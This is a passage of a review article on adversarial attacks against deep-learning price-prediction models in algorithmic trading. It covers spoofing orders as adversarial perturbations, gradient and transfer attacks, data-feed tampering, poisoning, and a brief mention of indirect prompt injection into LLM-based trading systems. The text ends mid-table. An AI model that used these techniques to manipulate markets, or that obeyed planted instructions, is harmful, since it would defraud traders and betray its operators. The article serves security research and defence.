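# Adversarial robustness of deep-learning models in algorithmic trading: what is known and why it has been little studied

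## How does a trading model work, and where could an attacker reach it?

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of financial instruments by software that automatically determines at least part of each order. The software may follow fixed rules or use a neural network, a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers (its parameters) are set by training on past data. Adversarial robustness is how well such a network keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its input to cause errors. Computer scientists have studied this mostly with images, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a network assign the wrong label. A trading model's output, unlike that of most image classifiers, becomes an order to buy or sell, so an attacker who takes the other side of that order can profit from a mistake.

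European law defines algorithmic trading broadly. According to guidance from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, a trade is algorithmic if a computer algorithm sets any one parameter of the order: whether to send it, when, at what price, for how many shares, or how to manage it afterwards (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). This applies even if a trader approves each order by hand. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is not covered, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade.

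### One decision, from data to order

The raw material for many of these systems is the order book, an exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders. Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*, put the share of the world's financial markets that work this way at more than half. A trader who submits a limit order commits to buy or sell up to a stated number of shares at a stated price or better. If nobody on the other side will meet that price, the order joins the book and waits. A market order is one that finds a match at once. Here is a small invented book for one share:

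| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | €10.04 | 600 |
| Sell | €10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | €10.02 | 300 |
| Buy | €10.00 | 400 |
| Buy | €9.99 | 500 |
| Buy | €9.98 | 700 |

The highest buying price, €10.00, is the bid. The lowest selling price, €10.02, is the ask, and the mid price is halfway between them, at €10.01. Orders at better prices trade first, and at equal prices the older order trades first. A new order to buy at €9.98 therefore waits behind the 700 shares already there and another 900 at better prices. A trader can cancel a waiting order before it trades, and doing so is ordinary behaviour. *KANFormer for Predicting Fill Probabilities via Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books* (2025) starts from the fact that many orders are cancelled or expire.

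A small trading system could receive data on this order book from a broker, the firm that passes orders to the exchange and sends market information back. In this example, preprocessing reduces the data to a single number, the imbalance between buyers and sellers, which is shares wanted minus shares offered, divided by the total. With 1,600 wanted and 1,400 offered, the imbalance is 200/3,000, or about 0.07. Real systems compute many such inputs. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) report in *Taking Over the Stock Market* that more than 80% of price-prediction models use technical indicators, which are calculated from past trading, such as averages and trends. The alternative is fundamental indicators, such as balance sheets and economic reports.

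The price-prediction model comes next. The crude one in the example predicts "up" when the imbalance is above 0.2, "down" when it is below −0.2, and "no change" otherwise. A neural network does the same job with far more inputs and a boundary learned from data. A trading rule then turns the forecast into an action, such as "on 'up', buy 300 shares at the ask". *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) describes this part as proprietary logic that allows for transaction costs, the queue in the order book, delays and regulation. Nehemya and colleagues observe that people still write most such rules by hand, so the weaknesses particular to machine learning are mainly in the price-prediction model.

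At an imbalance of 0.07, the system does nothing. Then a pension fund posts an order to buy 600 shares at €9.98. The imbalance rises to 800/3,600, or 0.22, the forecast changes to "up", and the rule generates an order to buy 300 shares at €10.02, for €3,006. Before the order leaves the firm, it must pass the risk limits. ESMA lists those that EU firms must run: price collars, which stop orders priced too far from the market; maximum values and volumes per order; a cap on the number of messages; and a throttle on repeated automatic execution. Some of these must be hard blocks, which the trader cannot override. The order is small and at the market price, so it passes them all. It buys the 300 shares on offer, and the ask rises to €10.03.

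The whole sequence may last a few milliseconds. *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015) defines high-frequency trading as the fast, automated trading of large numbers of securities. Trading at this speed leaves no time for a person to check the input.

Before a system trades real money, its owners usually run a backtest. They replay recorded market data, let the system trade on it, and calculate the cumulative return, which is the percentage gain or loss on the starting capital over the whole period. The recorded prices and orders do not change in response to the system's trades. In the live market the purchase above lifts the ask to €10.03, but in a replay the next recorded book still shows 300 shares at €10.02, because nobody bought them on the day. Backtesting software also has to guess whether a waiting order would have filled. Goldblum and colleagues adopt a generous assumption from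 commercial software, that any trade at the order's price fills it. A more fundamental limitation is that a backtest exposes a model only to conditions that once occurred, and the model can behave wildly on inputs missing from the historical record.

### What makes a change adversarial

The pension fund's order changed the model's input, and the forecast changed with it, as it should. Suppose instead that the order for 600 shares comes from a trader who owns the 300 shares on offer at €10.02 and doesn't want to buy any. The order book looks the same, so the system buys the 300 shares, and the trader then cancels the buy order. The trader has sold at €10.02 a share instead of the €10.00 available in an immediate sale, a gain of €6 in total.

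The trader's order is an adversarial perturbation: a small change to a model's input, chosen to make its output wrong. The usual formula, in the form that *CARTL* (2021), a paper on robust image classifiers, gives it, is

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the true input, *f* the model, *θ* its parameters and *y* the correct answer. The loss *L* increases as the model's output moves away from *y*. Training tries to lower the loss, while the attacker looks for the change *δ* that raises it most. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) combines these goals by nesting the attacker's maximization inside the trainer's minimization. The condition on the right keeps the change small. With *p* = ∞, it limits the change to each input number to *ε*. With *p* = 2, it limits the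 overall length of the change, which is the square root of the summed squares.

For images, a small *ε* keeps the change invisible. Invisibility is a less obvious measure in a market, and Goldblum and colleagues limit the attacker's capital instead. Their attacker can change the model's input only by placing orders, which alter the order book and so produce *δ*. The capital required is what the attacker would pay if all those orders traded, which in the example is 600 × €9.98, or €5,988. The cost of the attack is the change in the value of the attacker's holdings from start to finish. Fees aside, the decoy order costs nothing as long as nobody sells into it before the attacker withdraws it, and other people's orders for 1,600 shares are ahead of it in the queue.

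The *y* in the formula, the correct answer, is also a problem for trading models. Unlike a photograph's label, the correct answer to a price forecast is not known until the price has moved, so an attacker who wants to maximise the error has to know the future. Nehemya and colleagues point out that the attacker's change may spoil a forecast that already suited the attacker. The more plausible attacks on trading models are therefore targeted. The attacker picks the answer they want, such as "up", and minimises the loss against that answer.

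An attacker usually finds the right *δ* with a gradient, a list that gives, for each input, how fast the output would change if that input moved slightly. In the toy model, every 100 extra shares on the buy side raise the imbalance by about 0.031, and every 100 on the sell side lower it by about 0.036. At that rate, about 430 extra buy-side shares would raise the imbalance from 0.07 to 0.2, but it takes just over 500 because each extra share adds a little less than the last. Gradient attacks therefore take a short step, recompute the gradient and step again. Projected gradient descent, the best-known version, moves *δ* back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside. A trader also has to round to whole shares. The software that trains networks already computes gradients, even for networks with thousands of inputs.

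To compute a gradient directly, the attacker needs the model's parameters. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call an attack with full knowledge of the model "white-box". They justify studying such attacks as a test against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and typically submits inputs and reads the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between: the attacker may know the network's layout but not its parameters. Trading fits the black-box category awkwardly because an attacker can't query a rival's trading model the way anyone can query an online image classifier. The attacker sees the model's output only as orders mixed in with everyone else's.

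That makes the transfer attack important. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar market data, computes the perturbation on the substitute, where it knows every parameter, and uses it on the real target. When this works, it is because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. In the example, an attacker unsure of the rival's threshold might guess it and add a margin, using 900 shares instead of 600 to bring the imbalance to 0.28.

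The other obstacle is time, because the book changes before an attacker can compute a perturbation for its current state. A universal perturbation avoids this problem. The attacker searches historical data in advance for one fixed change that misleads the model on as many past inputs as possible, then applies it to new inputs. A simple example is "Add 600 shares two cents below the bid", which flips the forecast for the book above but would fail on one with 1,000 shares wanted and 2,000 offered. Goldblum and colleagues name three things that the simplest white-box attack requires and no real trader has: the right answer, the rest of the time series, and the rival's parameters. An attack that is targeted, universal and transferred needs none of them.

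### Four points of entry

An attacker can place orders in the market without breaking into any system. They need a trading account, enough capital to back the orders, and a connection fast enough to withdraw them in time. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this is a direct way to reach a model. Someone who tampers with a stop sign has to hope that a camera picks up the alteration as intended, whereas an exchange copies an order straight into the data that every trader receives. However, the attacker can only add and withdraw their own orders, in whole shares, and cannot alter anyone else's. The attack can cost almost nothing, but it is risky, because a large seller arriving at the wrong moment would leave the attacker with 600 unwanted shares. A gain of €6 is also small, so a profitable attacker has to repeat the trick many times, and each repetition adds to the exchange's records.

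Traders called this spoofing long before anyone thought of aiming it at a neural network. The US statute that the futures regulator CFTC (2013) interprets defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". One of the regulator's examples is the use of multiple orders to give a false appearance of market depth, which is what the 600 shares do. Withdrawing an order placed in good faith is not spoofing. According to MacKenzie (2022), in *Spoofing*, the practice was once a valued skill in face-to-face trading, though it has since become a crime. Goldblum and colleagues regard a spoofer's orders as naive, hand-made adversarial perturbations. Optimisation might let an attacker use smaller orders and place them where they look least odd.

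An attacker on the data feed changes the information that a trading system receives about the market, without acting in the market itself. Nehemya and colleagues describe three such attackers: an intruder on the connection between a broker and one trading system, a dishonest broker, and an honest broker whose systems someone else has taken over. The intruder reaches a single victim, while a broker's feed reaches every client who relies on it. The attacker needs no capital and doesn't risk an unwanted purchase, because the altered figures exist only on the victim's side. The attacker can also change the prices themselves more freely than decoy orders can. However, the attack requires a break-in or a position of trust, and someone may detect it by comparing the feed with another source. Because errors are common in fast market data, some systems filter out abnormal jumps, so the attacker has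 to stay within the range of ordinary fluctuations.

Some systems read news, company reports or social media, so an attacker only needs to publish something the system will pick up. Posting on social media is easy, though breaking into the account of a company or news agency is much harder. Nehemya and colleagues note that hackers have already made money on the stock market by spreading fake news, but fake news misleads people as well as machines and doesn't exploit a weakness specific to neural networks. An adversarial text changes a few words or characters so that the model interprets the text differently while a human reader does not. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this is harder than with images because text is made of discrete units, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts, and the altered text has to keep its meaning. For systems that use a large language model to read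 text, they also describe indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in the text and the model treats them as commands.

Control over the firm's own code or parameters gives an attacker the most power and is normally the hardest to get, since it takes an insider, an intrusion or a compromised supplier. Vassilev and colleagues divide it into control of the training data, the model's parameters, and the source code, including the open-source libraries it depends on. They call tampering with training "poisoning" and altering the inputs of a finished model "evasion". Firms also buy algorithms and data from suppliers. ESMA holds a firm fully responsible for the third-party algorithms it uses, and suggests fresh testing when it replaces an outside provider or a data feed. An attacker who can rewrite the trading rule does not need a carefully chosen perturbation, so most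 of this is ordinary computer security. Theft of the parameters is an exception, because a stolen copy changes nothing inside the firm but turns a black-box attack through the order book into a white-box one.

The risk limits only partly protect against the first three routes. They check the outgoing order, which may have a normal size and price even when the system has been deceived. For example, the pension fund's 600 shares and the decoy's 600 shares lead to the same purchase for €3,006. The limits cap the damage from a single mistake and the throttle stops endless repetition, but neither detects that the forecast behind the order was wrong.

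### Robust to what?

The word "robust" covers at least three different properties of a trading model. Robustness to random noise concerns accidental disturbances, such as software bugs, mistaken orders and other people's ordinary trading. Suppose that six orders of 100 shares reach the invented book, each as likely to be a buy as a sell. The forecast flips to "up" only if all six are buys, a chance of one in 64, and it cannot flip to "down" at all. An attacker who makes all six orders buys flips the forecast every time, with the same number of shares and the same model. In the formula, robustness to noise depends on the average loss over random changes *δ*, while robustness to an adversary depends on the maximum loss. The more inputs a model has, the less likely random changes are to push all of them in the harmful direction, and the larger the gap between the average and the maximum can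 be. Training on noisy market data may therefore teach a model to withstand small random changes but not small changes chosen by an attacker.

When a market changes, the relation between a model's input and the outcome shifts, even though nobody has tampered with the input and it may be accurate. *Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021), a paper on option pricing, explains that finance is prone to this because most of the data are backward-looking, there is only one history to learn from, and a model trained in a calm period or under old regulations may soon face different conditions. In the example, large buyers might start to split their orders, so that a visible imbalance no longer predicts a rise. The obvious remedy is to retrain on newer data, but this does not in itself protect against an attacker and could even help one. Data collected while somebody is spoofing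 contain the spoofing, and a model retrained on them may learn to discount the decoys or, if the attacker is patient, to expect what the attacker wants it to expect.

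## How does research on trading models compare with research on image classifiers?

Researchers who attack image classifiers test their methods on the same images, under the same limits, and compare their published scores. Few researchers attack trading models, and each group has largely set its own test conditions. The difference is partly due to neglect and partly because markets lack several features that make images convenient to study.

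### Counting the papers

In *The Ephemeral Threat*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025) reviewed about 7,000 peer-reviewed papers from 2013 to 2023 and found six on algorithmic trading systems under adversarial manipulation. *SAMLAF*, a project poster by Apruzzese and Rizvani, gives a count of five but does not name the papers. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) lists six by name, so readers can check that count.

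Two of the six are the papers by Goldblum and colleagues and by Nehemya and colleagues, which the previous section drew on. The other four are:

- Chen and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial attacks against reinforcement learning-based portfolio management strategy*, about software that learns by trial and reward how to divide money among assets;
- Gallagher and colleagues (2022), *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*;
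- Dang-Nhu and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial attacks on probabilistic autoregressive forecasting models*;
- Mode and Hoque (2020), *Adversarial examples in deep learning for multivariate time series regression*.

The last two are about forecasting in general, so the number devoted to finance is smaller still. All six date from 2020 to 2022.

"Six in 7,000" is slightly misleading, because none of the six papers appeared at the nine leading security conferences the review started from. Two appeared in journals, three at conferences on machine learning or AI in finance, and one at a workshop. The researchers presumably found them through their additional search of 390 papers on Google Scholar. If so, they found nothing on the subject in a decade of papers from the main security conferences.

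The 2026 review by Rizvani and colleagues was larger but had a narrower aim, which was to find out whether anyone had tested trading systems that use large language models. They collected 2,169 papers from the same nine security conferences, for January 2024 to September 2025, and 23,038 papers from four conferences on machine learning and language processing (NeurIPS, ICML, ACL and EMNLP), for 2020 to 2025. A program searched the 25,207 abstracts for at least one word from each of three lists. One list covered security ("attack", "manipulation", "risk"), another covered finance ("trading", "stock", "market"), and the third covered language models, along with general terms such as "machine learning". Only three papers passed, and neither they nor their 241 references were relevant. A broader search on Google Scholar found 14 candidates, whose citations led to another 871 papers, but none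 of these reported a test of a trading system driven by a language model.

That filter probably missed relevant papers. ICML published the paper by Dang-Nhu and colleagues in 2020, so it fell within the 2026 search, but it is not among the three that passed. The list of language-model terms probably excluded it, since a paper on forecasting need not use any of them in its abstract. The 2026 review is therefore good evidence that almost nobody had attacked trading systems that read news with a language model, but weaker evidence about attacks on price-prediction models.

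Both reviews also excluded preprints, and neither started from finance journals. The 2026 review did not collect papers from ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, although its authors hoped to find some of these through citations. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (Faghan, 2020), a preprint with two attacks on trading agents trained by reinforcement learning, fell outside the rules. Rizvani and colleagues mention another such paper, by Deza, Rowat and Papernot (2020), on systems that forecast prices from the sentiment of text. No literature search can find tests that a trading firm ran on its own models and kept private.

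Even with a generous allowance for these omissions, few papers on algorithmic trading examine what an adversary could do to it. Łaniewski and Ślepaczuk (2024), in *Enhancing literature review with LLM and NLP methods. Algorithmic trading case*, filtered a database of 136 million research papers and identified 14,342 on algorithmic trading, published between 1956 and early 2020.

Research on trading models has picked up a little since 2023. Two papers from one group, Rizvani and colleagues (2025, 2026), introduce new attacks, one on prices and one on headlines. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (January 2026) addresses defence. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on all kinds of financial AI, based on a search that included preprints. It sorts the attacks into 17 types, but much of the work it covers concerns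 fraud detection, credit scoring and identity checks.

### What image researchers share

The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. A digital photograph stores each pixel's colours as numbers from 0 to 255, and the usual rule allows an attacker to change each number by at most 8 (*p* = ∞ and *ε* = 8/255 in the notation of the previous section). Researchers who follow this rule on these photographs can compare their results.

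Research on image classifiers also uses standard attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) is typical. It reports accuracy on unaltered photographs, under a single-step gradient attack, under projected gradient descent with 20 steps and with 100, and under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that researchers widely regard as the most reliable test.

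A reliable test matters because a weak attack can make a fragile model look robust. In a problem called gradient masking, a network's gradients give an attacker little useful information, but the network still fails easily against other attacks. Goldblum and colleagues suspected this in one of their own trading models, an LSTM (a network designed for sequences). It resisted gradient attacks better than their other models, but orders computed on a different model fooled it most often of all. Image researchers now have tools to check for masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, detected it in 11 of 12 known cases.

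RobustBench combines these conventions in a leaderboard and a "Model Zoo", a collection of the most robust models, which anyone can download and attack. Its organisers also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence, so that a model can't keep a high rank merely because its makers tuned it to pass AutoAttack.

Research on image classifiers has the advantage of having measured how well its models withstand attack, but it has not made them robust. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much accuracy networks lose when they are made robust, reports that an ordinary network can label 99.44% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The robust models in its comparison label 82–94% of untouched photographs correctly and only 27–64% under AutoAttack. The loss of accuracy is still substantial when the networks compared have the same design. Some models elsewhere score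 higher under attack. *Auto-ART* takes ten models from a March 2026 snapshot of RobustBench, one of which reaches 66.1%, and CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party tracker, lists a model from 2023 at 71.1%. Even that model mislabels almost three in ten photographs under attack.

Image researchers also have certified defences, which calculate a distance for a given input and prove that no perturbation within it can change the model's answer. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) divides these defences into three families and names two as the strongest against perturbations limited by overall length (*p* = 2). One of the two designs the network to limit how fast its output can change as the input changes, so a small perturbation cannot change the answer if the leading class is far enough ahead. *LipNeXt* (2026)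 scales this approach to networks with a billion parameters.

Randomized smoothing works with any existing model. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiable networks, gives the distance within which the averaged answer is safe:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

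Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* are the averaged probabilities of the two leading classes, and Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. If *σ* is 0.5 and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and "dog" 0.10, *R* is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. A well-calibrated price-prediction model will rarely give one class such a high probability. If it gives "up" 0.37 and "down" 0.33, *R* is only 0.027, less than a twentieth as much. An overconfident price model would have a larger certificate, but the certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right.

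Speed is another obstacle. *LipNeXt* reports that certifying one image by smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model, which is a lot for a system that trades within milliseconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a method that makes certification almost ten times faster, and networks with a built-in limit avoid the repeated runs. These methods might suit slower trading systems, but none of the trading experiments in the table below uses certification.

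### What exists for trading

Trading researchers do have some shared data and code. LOBSTER, a data company, supplies academics with historical order books from the Nasdaq exchange. Nehemya and colleagues published the code of their attack. Apruzzese and Rizvani found so few open tools that they had to build a profitable trading system before they could attack one, and they released it publicly. Public benchmarks exist for financial language models, but Rizvani and colleagues report that nobody had tested an adversarial attack against them.

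A common test is still missing. The table sets the usual image test beside four trading experiments.

| Test | Data | Limit on the attacker | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | CIFAR-10 photographs | 8/255 per colour value | Accuracy under attack |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Order books of three US shares, 2019 | $100,000 of capital | Fall in accuracy |
| Nehemya and colleagues | One-minute prices of large US shares, 2017–2018 | 0.02% of the share price | Percentage of inputs given the attacker's chosen forecast |
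| Rizvani and colleagues, 2025 | Prices of 38 shares over two years | A small price change on one day | Cumulative return |
| Rizvani and colleagues, 2026 | Share prices and news headlines over 14 months | Headlines on one day | Cumulative return |

The trading results can't be ranked against one another, because even measures with similar names differ. When Goldblum and colleagues report how often a prepared set of orders "fooled" a model, they count only inputs that the model had classified correctly and that did not already belong to the attacker's chosen class. Nehemya and colleagues count every input that ends up with the chosen forecast, including those that would have received it anyway. If a model forecasts "up" half the time and the attacker wants "up", an attack that does nothing scores 0% on the measure of Goldblum and colleagues and 50% on that of Nehemya and colleagues.

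Researchers also work with stand-ins for the private models of trading firms. Goldblum and colleagues built simple models for testing and did not try to match the firms' own. A CIFAR-10 researcher can download the strongest published defence and try to break it, whereas a trading researcher usually attacks a model they trained themselves. Zeng and colleagues observe that many defences in finance have been tested only in simplified settings, far from real operating conditions. They call for robustness benchmarks designed for finance, which could not simply copy the one for images.

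### The right answer can move

A photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat after an attacker changes a few pixels. The method depends on this, because in the formula from the previous section the attacker varies the perturbation *δ* while the correct answer *y* stays fixed. If the model's original answer was correct, any change to it is therefore an error.

An order in the market can also change *y*. Goldblum and colleagues attacked models that forecast the size-weighted average price, which is the sum of each price in the order book times the number of shares at that price, divided by the total number of shares. In the invented book from the previous section, this average is €10.0087. The decoy order for 600 shares at €9.98 lowers it to €10.0039 because it adds shares at a low price. When the trader cancels the decoy, the average goes back up by about half a cent, even if nobody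 has traded and no other order has changed. If the decoy led the model to forecast "up", and half a cent is enough to count as a rise, cancelling the order makes the forecast correct.

The experiment does not capture this effect because it compares the forecast on the altered order book with the outcome in the original recording, which did not contain the decoy. This is a reasonable way to measure a model's sensitivity, but some of the forecasts counted as errors might have been right in a market that contained the decoy. Other traders may also respond to the decoy, which could change the outcome further.

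The standard formula for attacks on image classifiers suits the experiments that alter prices in a data feed better than those that place orders. The altered prices exist only in the data the victim receives, so the correct forecast stays the same until the victim's system trades.

### Dollars in place of pixels

The 8/255 limit on pixel changes in image attacks is a convention based on what people fail to notice. It is easy to enforce during projected gradient descent, which reduces any larger change to the limit. There is no equally obvious way to correct an attack that exceeds a limit on capital. An attacker who is €1,000 over budget could drop 100 shares at one price or 50 at each of two prices, and the choice may determine whether the attack works. Goldblum and colleagues therefore let each attack run until it succeeded or ran out of money. Image attacks use random starting points, but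 there was no natural way to pick one for the trading attacks, so they varied the step size at random instead.

Attackers must also order whole shares, which makes their possible moves coarser when the share price is high. In the period Goldblum and colleagues studied, Ford shares cost about $9 and Nvidia shares about $180, so a budget of $100,000 covered some 11,000 Ford shares but only about 555 Nvidia shares. Attacks on the Nvidia models did far less damage, and the researchers attribute this to the stock's high price and low trading volume. The same network design may therefore be more robust on one stock than on another for reasons unrelated to training.

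Robustness under one limit is also poor evidence of robustness under another. *Auto-ART* tested ten image models against several types of limit and found that the worst-case gap averaged 23.5 percentage points. A model trained to resist small changes in every input may therefore not resist a few large orders that fit within a budget.

Goldblum and colleagues measure stealth by relative size rather than capital. Relative size is the attacker's shares as a percentage of all the shares in the book. The 600-share decoy is 20% of the 3,000 shares already in the invented book, and anybody watching would see it. The attacks that worked on their Ford models averaged 0.4% or less, but there is no agreed figure below which an exchange's surveillance would miss a pattern of orders. An investigator can search months of trading records for repetition, whereas a person glances at a photograph once.

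Nehemya and colleagues express their limit as a percentage of the share price, because a one-dollar change is slight for a $2,000 share but enormous for a penny stock. It is fairer to compare their limit of 0.02% with the share's ordinary movement than with 8/255, which is about 3% of the brightness range. A share with an annual volatility of 20% typically moves by about 0.14% in five minutes, the period over which their models forecast. The perturbation is about a seventh of that, and would be a larger fraction on a calm day. A sensible benchmark might tie the limit to recent volatility, so that the attacker can change prices less when the market is quiet.

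### Old tests go stale

The CIFAR-10 photographs do not change, so a robustness score from 2020 can still be compared with one from 2026, whereas market data change over time. Nehemya and colleagues prepared their perturbations using data from three trading days in January 2018 and tested them on each of the following six weeks. The attack generally weakened with time and was least effective in a week when the market fell sharply. A robustness score for a trading model would therefore need a date and a description of the market on that date.

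Turbulence may help the attacker in other cases. Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, attacked models of consumer credit risk and found that the same attack did 1.97 times as much damage in periods of market stress as in calm ones. This result is hard to interpret because Baviskar trained separate models on calm and stressed periods, so the difference may come from the models rather than the conditions. Both models were also almost perfect before the attack, which is unusual for credit data and unlike anything in price prediction. Whether stress makes models more vulnerable is still worth studying, because results from a quiet month may not hold in a crash.

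A market benchmark would therefore need fresh data at regular intervals, but old and new scores would be hard to compare because they would come from different tests. Organisers could rerun earlier models on each new period, but only if the owners had made them public.

### What a fall in accuracy means

Before any attack, image classifiers are nearly perfect, while price-prediction models do only slightly better than guessing. One of the networks that Goldblum and colleagues trained on Ford shares chose correctly among "up", "down" and "no significant change" 36.56% of the time, compared with 33.33% for random guessing. This margin of 3.23 points is small but real, since it is nearly seven times the standard error of 0.48 points on 10,000 test inputs. Goldblum and colleagues note that profitable models typically beat the baseline by only a few points.

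Goldblum and colleagues tested their models with random orders and concluded that the models are robust to noise. With a budget of more than $2 million, these orders lowered one network's accuracy from 36.56% to 33.12%. A loss of 3.44 points would be minor for an image classifier, but it left this network no better than guessing. Their LSTM kept most of its advantage over guessing, falling from 36.40% to 35.54%, so the conclusion holds for some of the models but not for others.

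Orders chosen by the attack lowered the first network's accuracy by 29.34 points, to 7.22%, far below the 33.3% expected by chance. The network had started only 3.23 points above chance, so most of the fall came from forecasts it would otherwise have got right by luck. Random guesses would stay at 33.3% under any attack because they don't depend on the order book. A network with no skill, but with a fixed response to each order book, would also start at 33.3% and might fall just as far. The 7.22% figure therefore shows how easily orders can change the network's forecasts, but is a poor measure of how much useful prediction the attack destroyed.

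It also comes from an attack that requires knowing the correct answer in advance. A trader who knew which way Ford shares would move in the next ten seconds could profit by trading them, without deceiving anyone. The success rate of targeted attacks is therefore a more relevant measure.

Trading errors also differ in how much money they cost. Suppose a system earns one cent a share when it trades in the right direction, loses one cent when it trades in the wrong direction, and earns nothing when it stays out. It correctly forecasts "up" 100 times. An attack that changes 30 of these forecasts to "no change" costs 30 cents a share in missed gains. An attack that changes 15 of them to "down" costs the same, because each change turns a one-cent gain into a one-cent loss. The first attack reduces accuracy twice as much, but the financial damage is identical. Real price movements also vary in size,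 so one wrong forecast before a large movement can cost more than dozens before small ones.

A wrong forecast can even be profitable, because it may keep the system out of a losing trade or leave it with cash for a better one later. In the two-year simulation that Apruzzese and Rizvani describe, just over 60% of the altered prices lowered the system's final return, and the rest left it unchanged or raised it. Measuring only accuracy can also understate the effect of an altered price. In one of their examples, the altered price barely changed the network's forecasts, but it changed one trading decision, and that changed every decision after it.

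## Can a trader fool a price-prediction model by placing orders?

A trader can fool a price-prediction model, at least in a replay of recorded market data. Goldblum and colleagues used orders worth about $24,000 on average to turn four in five of one network's correct forecasts for Ford shares into wrong ones. Orders they prepared in advance on one network also misled another. The researchers did not measure whether the attacker would have made money. In two other experiments, attackers reduced their victims' profits in simulated markets, though one attacker also lost money.

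### What the models see

Goldblum and colleagues used a month of Nasdaq order-book data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, from September and October 2019. The data contain a snapshot of the order book every hundredth of a second, with the ten best buying prices, the ten best selling prices and the number of shares at each. They kept only the first hour of each day, when trading is heaviest. They trained their models on 16 days and tested them on the last four.

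The models don't receive these 40 numbers. Preprocessing reduces each snapshot to the size-weighted average price:

$$\mathrm{SWA}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{20}p_k\,s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{20}s_k}$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is one of the 20 buy and sell prices, and *s<sub>k</sub>* is the number of shares at that price. A model takes 6,000 of these averages, covering sixty seconds of trading, and forecasts whether the average will be higher, lower or about the same ten seconds later.

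Suppose that buyers want 100 shares at $9.00 and sellers offer 100 at $9.02. The average is $9.010. If a trader offers another 50 shares at $9.02, it becomes (100 × 9.00 + 150 × 9.02)/250, or $9.012. The extra seller has raised the "price" that the model sees, although extra supply would normally suggest a fall. More generally, adding *n* shares at price *p* to a book of *N* shares changes the average by

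$$\frac{n\,(p-\mathrm{SWA})}{N+n}$$

An order therefore has more effect the further its price is from the average. In a book with ten selling prices a cent apart, from $9.02 to $9.11, an order to sell 50 shares at $9.11 would move the average about ten times as far as the same order at $9.02, and would need only $4.50 more capital. It would also be much less likely to trade.

A trader who can only add shares cannot push the average above the highest or below the lowest of the 20 prices, but someone who broke into the data feed could change the prices themselves. The choice of input also affects how profitable a forecast can be. A rise from $9.010 to $9.012 earns nothing for somebody who has to buy at $9.02 and sell at $9.00. This problem is common with order-book models. *Deep limit order book forecasting* (2025) found that a network can forecast well without producing signals that anyone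 could trade on, so a changed forecast might not lead to a trade.

### Carrying an order forward

An unfilled order stays in the book, so it also changes the model's later inputs. Goldblum and colleagues wrote a simulation to account for this. If the attacker offers 50 shares at $9.02 halfway through the minute, the simulation adds 50 shares to every later snapshot that lists that price, until the recording contains a trade at $9.02. It then treats the attacker's whole order as filled and leaves it out of the remaining snapshots. If no such trade occurs, a single order can change 3,000 of the model's 6,000 inputs.

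Tracking the attacker's orders is awkward because the recording ranks prices from best to worst. When a new seller appears at $9.01, the price of $9.02 drops from first place to second, and the attacker's 50 shares at $9.02 have to move to a different column. The simulation therefore stores the data twice, once by rank and once by dollar price, and converts between the two at every step of the attack.

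To choose its orders, the attack needs to know how much one more share at a given price and moment would raise the loss *L*. Each step from the order to the loss is arithmetic with a derivative, so the chain rule gives the answer. For *a<sub>t</sub>* shares placed at price *p* in snapshot *t*, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_t}=\sum_{s\ge t}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\mathrm{SWA}_s}\cdot\frac{p-\mathrm{SWA}_s}{N_s}$$

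The first factor is the network's gradient, which measures how much the loss responds to the average in snapshot *s*. The second is how far one extra share moves that average, where *N<sub>s</sub>* is the number of shares in the book, including the attacker's. The sum covers the snapshots in which the order is still waiting. How long the order waits depends on the recording, not on the order's size, which keeps the derivative simple. In a live market, a large offer at $9.02 might attract a buyer or deter one.

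The attack follows this gradient for up to 200 steps and rounds any fraction of 0.05 or more up to a whole share.

### Chosen orders and random orders

Goldblum and colleagues trained three models for each stock. The linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The multilayer network has four layers of 8,000 units each, and the LSTM has three layers of 100. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original order books and the change in percentage points after the researchers added orders. Random guessing would score 33.33%.

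| Stock | Model | Accuracy (%) | Random orders | Chosen orders | Average capital for chosen orders |
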